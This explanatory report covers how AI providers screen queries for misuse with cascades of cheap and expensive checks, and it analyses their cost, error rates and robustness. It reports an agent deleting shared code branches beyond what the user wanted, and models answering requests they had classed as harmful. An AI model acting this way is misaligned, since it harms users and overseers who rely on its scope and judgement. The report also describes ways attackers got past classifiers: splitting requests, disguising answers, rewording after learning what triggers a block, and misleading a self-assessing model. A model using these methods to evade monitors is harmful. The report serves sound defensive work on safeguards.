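# Tiered screening of AI model queries under throughput and latency limits

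## Why AI providers screen queries in tiers

Tiered screening checks an AI model's traffic for misuse in stages. A check that takes little compute runs on every query, and one that takes more runs only on the small share that the first check passes on. Each check scores a query, a response or a whole conversation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use some version of tiered screening, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. Airports and seaports have screened passengers and cargo in a similar way for decades, and specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how to use scarce resources, have modelled how well it works there.

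Providers worry most about users getting help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They train their models to refuse such requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training. When Anthropic tested jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against a model with no separate checks, and 4.4% succeeded with Anthropic's first generation of checks in place. However, such checks are difficult to run on every query.

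### Volume, cost and delay

ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. It then had over 700 million weekly users. By September 2026, OpenAI's products had more than a billion, as Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach*. The US Transportation Security Administration screened about 708 million airport passengers in all of 2015, according to the Government Accountability Office. At its mid-2025 rate, ChatGPT received that many messages in about seven hours.

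Most of the queries that providers screen are mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of a representative sample of conversations. The study did not measure misuse, but it gives a rough idea of the conversations a check has to search for it.

The more accurate checks tend to be language models, which are expensive to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a model about as capable as the one it guards could double the cost of the service. Anthropic's first generation of checks used smaller models and still added 23.7% to computing costs. An activation probe adds very little cost because it is a small classifier that reads internal numbers the guarded model computes anyway. The better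 probes that Kramár and colleagues built cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. But probes are more fragile. For example, those trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

Providers sometimes monitor traffic broadly. OpenAI checks all tool-using traffic on its GPT-6 Astra model for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as having a "significant compute cost". Broad monitoring is therefore possible but expensive, so a provider has to decide which traffic justifies the expense.

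Screening takes time as well as money. Throughput is the number of queries a system can handle per second, and latency is the delay a user experiences. If a check occupied one processor for one second, checking 29,000 messages a second would take 29,000 processors, while checking one message in twenty would take 1,450. Adding processors raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency, because anyone whose message is checked still waits the full second. A light check can be too quick to notice. The first check in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, takes 8 milliseconds per request. Heavier safeguards are more noticeable, and OpenAI warns users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

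The usual compromise is a cascade, a series of checks in which each later check uses more compute and receives only the queries that an earlier one sends on. In a two-stage cascade, the first stage checks all traffic using less compute and escalates some queries, meaning it sends them to the second stage. The escalation rate is the share of all traffic that the first stage escalates. A query counts as flagged only when the system as a whole decides to act on it, for example by refusing to answer. Anthropic compares escalation to passing a request to a manager, and notes that this kind of first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they do not turn into refusals.

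### Two kinds of error

A check's false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it marks as harmful, and its miss rate is the share of harmful queries that it lets through. Writers on airport security call these the false alarm rate and the false clear rate.

Many checks give each query a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which a query counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so no setting minimises both. *Making Skies Safer* (2008), a survey of airport screening from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gives the extreme case of an airport that lets everyone board without a search, which would have a false alarm rate of 0% and a false clear rate of 100%.

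The choice of threshold depends on whether a false positive or a missed case of misuse does more harm, and providers have judged this differently for different kinds of misuse. Kramár and colleagues, who worked on cyberattacks, gave false positives the most weight because harmful prompts in that field closely resemble ordinary security work. Anthropic made the opposite choice for biology, where misuse could be catastrophic. It launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, although it expected this to frustrate legitimate users (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The blocked queries went to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback.

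A better check can reduce one type of error without increasing the other, which changing the threshold can't do. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the Fable 5 check on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new version still generally flags harmful material, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate for either version.

A cascade may lose some accuracy in exchange for using less compute. *CT0* compares a cascade with running a compute-intensive check on every request, using a test set of 2,210 requests. The compute-intensive check alone missed about 3.5% of the harmful requests. The cascade missed 5.6%, but it ran that check on only about a third of the requests. Both had false positive rates of 14 to 15%. However, 2,000 of the test requests were harmful. Harmful requests are a much smaller share of real traffic, so a larger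 share of flags there would be false positives.

### A worked example

If a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, each a user's query and the model's response, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it handles 100 harmful exchanges a day. This example assumes that the provider's cascade has the same rates that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports for Anthropic's system: the first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic, and the system flags 0.05%.

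| Group of exchanges | Number a day | Harmful among them | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Escalated to the second stage | 550,000 | at most 100 | at most 1 in 5,500 |
| Flagged | 5,000 | at most 100 | at most 1 in 50 |

At most 2% of the flags can be right, and that is if the cascade misses nothing. The other 4,900 fall on harmless exchanges. Yet the false positive rate here is only 0.049%, or about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Most flags are wrong because of the base rate, meaning the share of all traffic that is harmful in the first place. If *p* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate of the whole system, then

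share of flags that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *p* at 1 in 100,000 and no misses, half of the flags would be right only if *f* fell to about 0.001%, roughly the base rate. This result depends heavily on the assumed value of *p*. If harmful exchanges were ten times as common, the ceiling on the share of flags that are right would rise from 2% to 20%. The same problem affects airport screening, where INFORMS notes that most alarms are false because the vast majority of passengers pose no threat.

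Using both stages lets a provider refuse far fewer exchanges without running the second stage on all traffic. With the first stage alone, a provider that refused every flagged exchange would turn away 550,000 a day, about one in eighteen. The second stage clears more than 99% of those while running on only 5.5% of the traffic. It cannot catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, because it screens only what the first stage escalates.

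### How airports and ports do it

From the early 1970s until 1998, US airports screened all passengers in the same way. The argument for doing so is that anyone could be a threat. Selective screening is justified on the grounds that most people are not, so an airport gets more from its expensive equipment by concentrating it on a few. Under the selective system that GAO described in 2014, everyone went through some screening, and a TSA program called Secure Flight chose some passengers for a more thorough search. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* explains that some were on a watch list for such searches, separate from the "no-fly" list of people whom airlines must not board. Secure Flight also picks some passengers at random, according to the trade publication HSToday. In 2011 the TSA added faster, lighter screening for passengers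 it judged to be low risk, which GAO reports was meant to focus resources on the others. Much of this sorting happens before passengers reach the airport and is based on who they are, whereas the first stage of an AI cascade usually works from the exchange itself.

Unpacking a shipping container by hand can take a crew hours, and a large port handles thousands of containers a day, so customs officers start with documents. For sea cargo bound for the United States, the carrier has to declare what is in each container, who sent it and who will receive it before the ship is loaded abroad. Software uses this information to calculate a risk score. Officers scan containers that have high scores with X-rays or gamma rays to see inside without opening them, then open the few that still look suspicious.

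### Where the comparison holds and where it may fail

Three features carry over fairly directly. Thorough checks are scarce in all of these settings. Between 1998 and 2001, for example, many US airports did not have enough explosives scanners even for the bags of selectees. Threats are rare, so most alarms are false, and with so few attacks to learn from, it is hard to tell whether a screening system is working. Adversaries also adapt, and INFORMS describes how a terrorist group could take a series of harmless flights to learn which of its members the system leaves alone. A trial run is any harmless or low-stakes attempt like this that an adversary uses to learn how the system treats them. AI providers expect similar behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 safety documentation for GPT-5 names persistent probing as the main way the company expects people to seek help with biological weapons.

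At least five differences between airport screening and query screening could matter, the most obvious being speed. A trial run at an airport requires a ticket and most of a day, whereas a user can rephrase a query and send it again in seconds. When Anthropic paid people to attack its cascade, Cunningham and colleagues counted about 198,000 attempts in roughly 1,700 hours, or nearly two a minute.

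It is also often easy for someone who loses an account with an AI provider to open another with a new email address, so they may easily shed a record of past behaviour. A traveller, by contrast, has one legal identity, and Secure Flight checks their full name and date of birth against its lists.

A user who tries and fails to get dangerous content from a model is rarely arrested. The query usually just goes unanswered, whereas a passenger who tries to carry a bomb through a security checkpoint is likely to face the police. OpenAI bans users who request content on biological weapons and says it may report them to law enforcement, but only in extreme cases.

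A provider can run a check while the AI model is still writing its answer, whereas a suitcase has to clear the search before the plane leaves. The check that Cunningham and colleagues describe scores the response in batches as it appears, and a flag partway through blocks the rest. Some of the checking time can therefore overlap with time the user would have spent waiting anyway.

Finally, a person can spread harm over many queries by dividing a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent. In OpenAI's tests of conversations about self-harm and violence, the user's intent typically became clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI has expanded the context it monitors for users it considers high risk, and has worked on safeguards that draw on more than one conversation.

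## The cheap and expensive checks providers use

AI providers mainly use five kinds of checks. They differ in what they read, how much compute they take and how much they depend on the model they guard.

| Check | What it reads | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | The text, to see whether it concerns a risky subject | Low |
| Activation probe | Numbers that the guarded model computes as it reads and writes | Almost none |
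| Small fine-tuned classifier | The text of the query, the response or both | Moderate, because a second model processes the text |
| Prompted language model | The conversation, along with written rules | High, sometimes as much as the guarded model |
| Self-assessment | The conversation, which the guarded model has already processed | Low |

### Topic filters

A topic filter is a small classifier that only determines what a text is about. In 2025, OpenAI used one as the first check in its biology safeguards for GPT-5. If the filter found that an exchange was related to biology, a reasoning monitor reviewed it. A reasoning monitor is a language model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict, so it takes far more compute than a topic filter.

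Judging whether a text concerns biology is much easier than judging whether it is dangerous, so a small, fast model can do it. But the filter also escalates every student's question about cell division. Even a perfect topic filter would have an escalation rate equal to the topic's share of traffic. A provider can probably handle that for a subject few people ask about, but a filter for programming would escalate nearly everything that software developers send. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics, so it can avoid escalating most ordinary biology questions.

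OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI changed what the models refuse after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks.

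OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra to test, all with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), one early variant without the separate biology classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. The classifiers probably made the difference, because the underlying model was the same. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

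### Activation probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations, one list in each of its layers. The model uses them to choose the next token and then normally discards them. An activation probe reads them first and calculates

*p* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, and the activation probe learns the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and the constant *b* in training. The sum inside the brackets is a raw score, which can be any number. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The result, *p*, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text so far.

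The calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues put the total at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters (learned weights) needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out computing the activations because the guarded model computes them anyway.

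Training an activation probe is harder than running one. A provider wants a score at every token so that it can stop a response partway through, but each training example has only one label, for the whole exchange. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

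Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each token a weight in training that grows exponentially with its score. Low-scoring tokens count for very little, so the activation probe is barely penalized for treating the harmless opening of a harmful response as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless response is penalized heavily, which suits a system where one flag blocks the rest of an answer. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

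They tested the resulting activation probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe when it read every layer, and more got past versions that read fewer. The every-layer probe did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and almost as well as the larger, which was based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The probe and both classifiers had thresholds that would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

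The activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, though this matters less in a first stage, where a flag leads only to escalation. The 1.4% may also be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as blocked if a flag came at any point, even late in the response. They also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test could not detect the problem with long prompts that Kramár and colleagues found.

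### Fine-tuned classifiers

Anthropic's first-generation checks, introduced in 2025 as Constitutional Classifiers, are small language models fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a particular task) to recognise dangerous content. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Language models use the rules to generate large numbers of artificial examples for training the classifiers.

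That system had one classifier for the query and another for the response. Attackers exploited this separation in two ways. Some split a harmful request into pieces that the query classifier did not flag. Others had the model disguise its answer so that the response classifier could not identify it as harmful without the query.

These tricks often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one trick and to 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive a poor answer. But the loss varied widely between the two tricks, and the researchers expect attackers to find others that reduce accuracy less.

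To address this, they used an exchange classifier, which reads each response together with its query. This took about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model had to read the responses. Most of the later work aimed to reduce that compute.

### What a cascade costs

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, which they built one after another:

1. The last-generation system has separate classifiers for queries and responses.
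2. The exchange classifier is a single model that reads both.
3. The two-stage cascade has a small exchange classifier as its first stage and a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as its second.
4. The production-grade system has an activation probe as its first stage. Its second stage combines the activation probe's score with that of a classifier based on Haiku 4.5.

| System | Relative compute | Refusal rate on production traffic | Serious findings | Attack queries |
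|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the savings in the last two rows. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, then

cost of the cascade = *c* + *e*

where *c* is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic and *e* is the escalation rate. In the two-stage cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The total is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A stricter escalation rule would hardly help. Even if the first stage escalated nothing at all, the cost would fall by less than a quarter.

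Reducing the first stage's compute saves much more. An activation probe uses almost no compute, so *c* is close to zero. At the 5.5% escalation rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on real traffic, the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. The table shows the same ratio (27.8 / 3.5 = 7.9).

When the first stage uses almost no compute, the cascade's total compute depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. The provider could escalate 43% of traffic before using as much compute as the two-stage cascade did. It could therefore lower the first-stage threshold to miss fewer harmful exchanges, although the second stage would then have more harmless exchanges to clear.

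Some of the saving comes from the newer Haiku 4.5 classifier rather than the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues say that running this classifier alone on all traffic would cost about a third as much as running the original exchange classifier, which would put it at 50 on the table's scale. But the costs of the two cascades both imply a figure of about 64, so the newer classifier may cut the cost by a factor closer to 2.3.

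Anthropic estimates that the production-grade system would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

Anthropic describes the production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which refused 0.38% of production traffic according to the company's 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured against the last-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073%. That system is a later implementation of the original design, with thresholds that the researchers chose for this comparison. The production-grade system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade did. However, the systems guarded different models at different times, so small differences between their rates may reflect different traffic.

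### Combining two scores

When the activation probe escalates an exchange, the production-grade system calculates a final score:

final score = 0.55 × activation probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

These are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. Suppose the system flags anything with a final score above zero. A disguised request might fool the classifier, which gives it −1, but get +3 from the activation probe. The final score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so the system flags it. A harmless question about poisons might get +2 from the activation probe and −4 from the classifier. Its final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the user gets an answer. In both cases one check corrects the other, which can happen only if they make different mistakes.

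The benefit can be calculated in a simplified case. If the random errors in the two scores have the same variance (a measure of their typical size) and a correlation of *r*, then the variance of the error in the combined score, relative to either one alone, is

0.55² + 0.45² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × *r* = 0.505 + 0.495*r*

Combining the two checks cuts the variance by about half if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but does not reduce it if they always make the same errors (*r* = 1).

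An activation probe and a text classifier may make different errors, because the probe uses the guarded model's internal activations while the classifier uses text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier on attempted jailbreaks were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the activation probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier also stopped more attacks, with less compute, than combining the two text classifiers. They chose the weights for each pair using the same data they tested it on, which tends to inflate the results. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the choice of weights probably explains little of the gain.

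### How strong the evidence of robustness is

Anthropic tested the systems by offering red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked across eight questions about weapons. In the table, a serious finding is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of serious findings by the number of attack queries and conclude that the production-grade system is the most robust of the four.

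These rates rest on very few findings. If findings occur independently and at a constant rate, the standard exact method gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| System | Serious findings per million queries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production grade | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

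The intervals overlap too much to rank the three newer systems, or to clearly separate the production-grade system from the last generation. Those two had 14 findings between them. If they were equally robust, the production-grade system would still have about a 15% chance of having at most one of the 14, because it received fewer attack queries.

The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the last generation's rate. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because findings aren't independent, since one skilled attacker may account for several.

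For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions, changed the rewards and showed red-teamers the criteria for a successful answer. The last two changes probably made attackers more effective, so the cascades may be better than their rates suggest. The evidence best supports the conclusion that Anthropic cut the computation its checks need about fortyfold without an obvious loss of robustness, though a substantial loss relative to the exchange classifier remains possible.

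The results for universal jailbreaks, which work on all the target questions, follow a similar pattern. Red-teamers found four against the last generation, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own account, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against either cascade in the bounty programme. But expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Finding none in a bounty programme therefore doesn't mean that a system is secure against the most capable attackers.

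Checks can fail even when the classifier is accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs around a classifier can serve an attacker as well as a jailbreak. A provider can also leave the checks off, as Anthropic did for about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Prompted language models and self-assessment

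A prompted language model is a general-purpose model instructed to judge whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. It needs no special training, and a provider can change the rules by editing the prompt. But the model has to read the rules and the whole conversation each time, so it uses more compute on long conversations than any other kind of check.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which tested models that have since been replaced, found that asking a general model whether a query was harmful worked much better than the specialised misuse detectors then on the market. In certain tests, some of those detectors caught almost none of the harmful questions, even undisguised ones. Models also often answered queries that they themselves classed as harmful. Claude 3.7 did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time, so a model that answers a harmful query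 may still have recognised the harm.

In self-assessment, the system adds a short hidden instruction after Claude responds, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Anthropic has used the method since June 2026.

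Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the guarded model has just processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory. A separate model would have to process the conversation from the beginning. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run the model, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). That is far less than a prompted model of similar ability would need, though more than an activation probe.

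With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it marked as high priority. The false positive rate was 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI check, so misuse that both models fail to flag doesn't count as a miss.

A false positive rate of 1% would also be too high for refusing queries automatically. It is about 20 times the share of traffic that the production-grade system refuses. The rate is more tolerable when the check produces a priority score to help people decide what to review.

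The method depends heavily on how capable the model is. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic tried it on models of four sizes, and at the same false positive rate the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. It also works for some kinds of misuse missing from its training examples. When researchers removed all the examples of financial fraud, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud cases. An activation probe or fine-tuned classifier is more likely to be limited to the categories its makers included.

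The main objection to self-assessment is that if an attacker's false story convinced Claude that a request was legitimate, Claude may still believe the story when it assesses the conversation. A separate classifier may be less capable, but O'Shei (2026) notes in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that it is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate.

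The evidence partly supports this worry. When Anthropic tested self-assessment to block attacks in real time, it reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. It stopped about a third of the attacks that would have succeeded, which is much worse than its results on ordinary traffic. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers noticing what triggers a block and rewording their requests. Attackers deceiving the model could produce the same result, and the two figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

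Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background, where users don't see the verdict. Zhang and colleagues report that this has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so a model that has complied with a harmful request can at least sometimes flag it. O'Shei expects providers to combine self-assessment with separate controls. That seems sensible, because self-assessment adds an understanding of context that small classifiers lack, and the separate controls remain in place if the main model is fooled.

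### Checking an agent's actions

Two-stage checks can also screen what a model does. Claude Code is an Anthropic programming agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission before such actions by default, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them, so it introduced auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks actions for the user. Auto mode has since become the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

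The main danger here is usually the agent's poor judgement, not a malicious user. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and it deleted copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

Auto mode first applies fixed rules. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the user's project, which are easy to review and undo. Other actions go to a classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model reviews the case in a second stage, reasoning in writing before it decides. The two prompts are identical except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

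Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates for the first stage alone and for the full cascade:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

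The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. It can only reverse alarms, so it never catches a danger that the first stage missed. The security blog mbgsec criticises auto mode for this, arguing that it uses its extra reasoning to avoid false positives when it could be looking for missed dangers.

The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement on running Claude Code with no checks, but possibly worse than carefully reviewing every action.

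The classifier reads much less than self-assessment does. It sees the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages Claude has read, since these may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. This is close to the independence O'Shei wants. The classifier did worse on the set of 52 actions when Anthropic put the removed text back.

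A version with still more text removed, which received only the actions and not the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions. But it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because their requests weren't in its input.

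## Deciding which queries get the expensive check

A provider that can run its second stage on only some of its traffic has to choose which exchanges to escalate. In theory, the best choice depends on how much a second check of each exchange would reduce expected harm, but the provider can't observe that reduction directly. The rules in use differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### The general rule

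Let *L*₁(*x*) be the expected harm from an exchange *x* if the provider acts on the first stage alone, and *L*₂(*x*) the expected harm if the second stage decides. Most of this harm comes from missed misuse, but it can also include the smaller cost of refusing harmless users. The expected gain from a second look is

*g*(*x*) = *L*₁(*x*) − *L*₂(*x*)

Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the provider escalates the exchange and 0 if it doesn't, and let *B* be the highest escalation rate that its capacity allows. The provider's problem is to

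minimise the average of *L*₁(*x*) − *d*(*x*)*g*(*x*), keeping the average of *d*(*x*) at or below *B*

The solution is to escalate an exchange when its gain *g*(*x*) is greater than a threshold λ. Suppose a provider escalates an exchange with a gain of 2 and passes over one with a gain of 5. Swapping them uses the same number of checks and reduces expected harm by 3 more. The provider can keep making such swaps until every escalated exchange has at least as large a gain as every exchange it passes over. The threshold λ is the gain at the dividing line between the two groups, so it rises when capacity for expensive checks is tight.

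The gain can be negative, because the second stage sometimes overturns a correct verdict. If the share of exchanges with a positive gain is smaller than *B*, the threshold falls to zero and the provider should leave some capacity unused. If some checks take more compute than others, as they do when some conversations are much longer, the provider should compare the gain per unit of compute with the threshold.

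The rule accounts for how bad a miss would be as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of serious help with a biological weapon can justify a second check when a 30% chance of an insulting joke does not. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing queries between lighter and heavier processing, also recommends considering the severity of a failure. It recommends allowing escalation after the model has started to answer, since a query that looked simple may turn out not to be.

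A more expensive check doesn't always perform better. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a 395-million-parameter classifier that matched much larger models that reason before giving a verdict, at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper suggests that the standard tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or that the task may not require reasoning. Either way, a provider needs to measure how much its second stage adds on its own traffic.

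### First-stage misses are final

If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage detects 90% of the harmful ones it receives, the cascade detects

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

A perfect second stage would raise the overall detection rate only to 95%, because it never receives the 5% of harmful queries that the first stage misses. If the second stage still catches 90% of the harmful queries it receives, improving the first stage from 95% to 99% would raise the overall rate to 89.1%.

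The 90% in this calculation applies only to exchanges that reach the second stage. A provider that tested the second stage on all harmful exchanges would also need to know how much the two checks' misses overlap. Suppose that out of 100 harmful exchanges, the first stage catches 95 and the second stage, working alone, would catch 90. The cascade catches 90 if the second stage would also have missed the five that the first stage misses, but only 85 if it would have caught them. Checks that make different mistakes help a provider that combines their scores, but here they increase the loss from not running both checks on everything.

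### Escalating everything above a low threshold

The simplest rule is to escalate every exchange whose first-stage score exceeds one low threshold and answer the rest. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. Let *H* be the harm from missing a harmful exchange, *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one, and *m* and *f* the second stage's miss rate and false positive rate. Without a second look, the expected harm is *pH*. With one, it is *pmH* + (1 − *p*)*fC*. The gain is therefore

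*g* = *p*(1 − *m*)*H* − (1 − *p*)*fC*

This rises with *p*, so a single threshold is the best rule when *H*, *C*, *m* and *f* are the same for every exchange. The first stage only needs to rank exchanges correctly by *p*, even if its estimates of *p* are inaccurate.

The best threshold can be very low. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (*H* = 100, *C* = 1), the second stage misses 10% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones, and λ is 0.05. The provider should then escalate any exchange with more than a 0.07% chance of being harmful, or about 1 in 1,500.

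Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of Anthropic's two-stage cascade low enough to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier red-teaming. That threshold then determined the escalation rate, so this approach holds the miss rate fixed and lets the number of expensive checks vary.

A low threshold matters because a lightweight check often misses many cases at a strict one. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained an activation probe to find conversations that could lead to significant harm, including ordinary requests for medical or financial advice. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of them, while the best language model tested caught 55%. The researchers suggest that a first stage could run at a false positive rate of 20 to 40%, where the probe catches many more. However,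 the second stage would then have to check at least a fifth of all harmless traffic, whereas Anthropic's two-stage cascade escalates only about a tenth of its traffic.

### Escalating only the uncertain middle

A provider can also let the first stage decide at both extremes. Exchanges with very low scores get an answer, those with very high scores get a refusal, and only those in between go to the second stage.

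The same formula shows when this makes sense. If the first stage can refuse exchanges on its own, it should do so when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*. In the example above, that happens when *p* is above about 1%. Beyond that point, a second look helps only by clearing harmless exchanges, and the gain becomes

*g* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* − *pmH*

This falls as *p* rises. The gain is therefore greatest at about 1%, and the provider should escalate exchanges with a probability of harm between 0.07% and 8.6%.

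This band is far from 50%, the point where a classifier is least sure whether an exchange is harmful. When an exchange has an even chance of being harmful, the provider in this example does better to refuse it outright, because the second stage would wrongly clear a tenth of harmful exchanges.

The upper threshold may also be of little use when misuse is very rare. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million exchanges a day, at most 1 in 50 of the exchanges that both stages flagged was harmful. If even the highest first-stage scores correspond to a probability below 8.6%, no exchange is suspicious enough to refuse without the second-stage check. The rule then becomes a single low threshold, and every exchange above it goes to the second stage.

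#### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a middle-band cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. An activation probe gives each prompt a score *s*, and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, determine the verdict:

- If *s* ≤ τ₁, the prompt counts as harmless.
- If τ₁ < *s* < τ₂, a language model decides.
- If *s* ≥ τ₂, the prompt counts as harmful.

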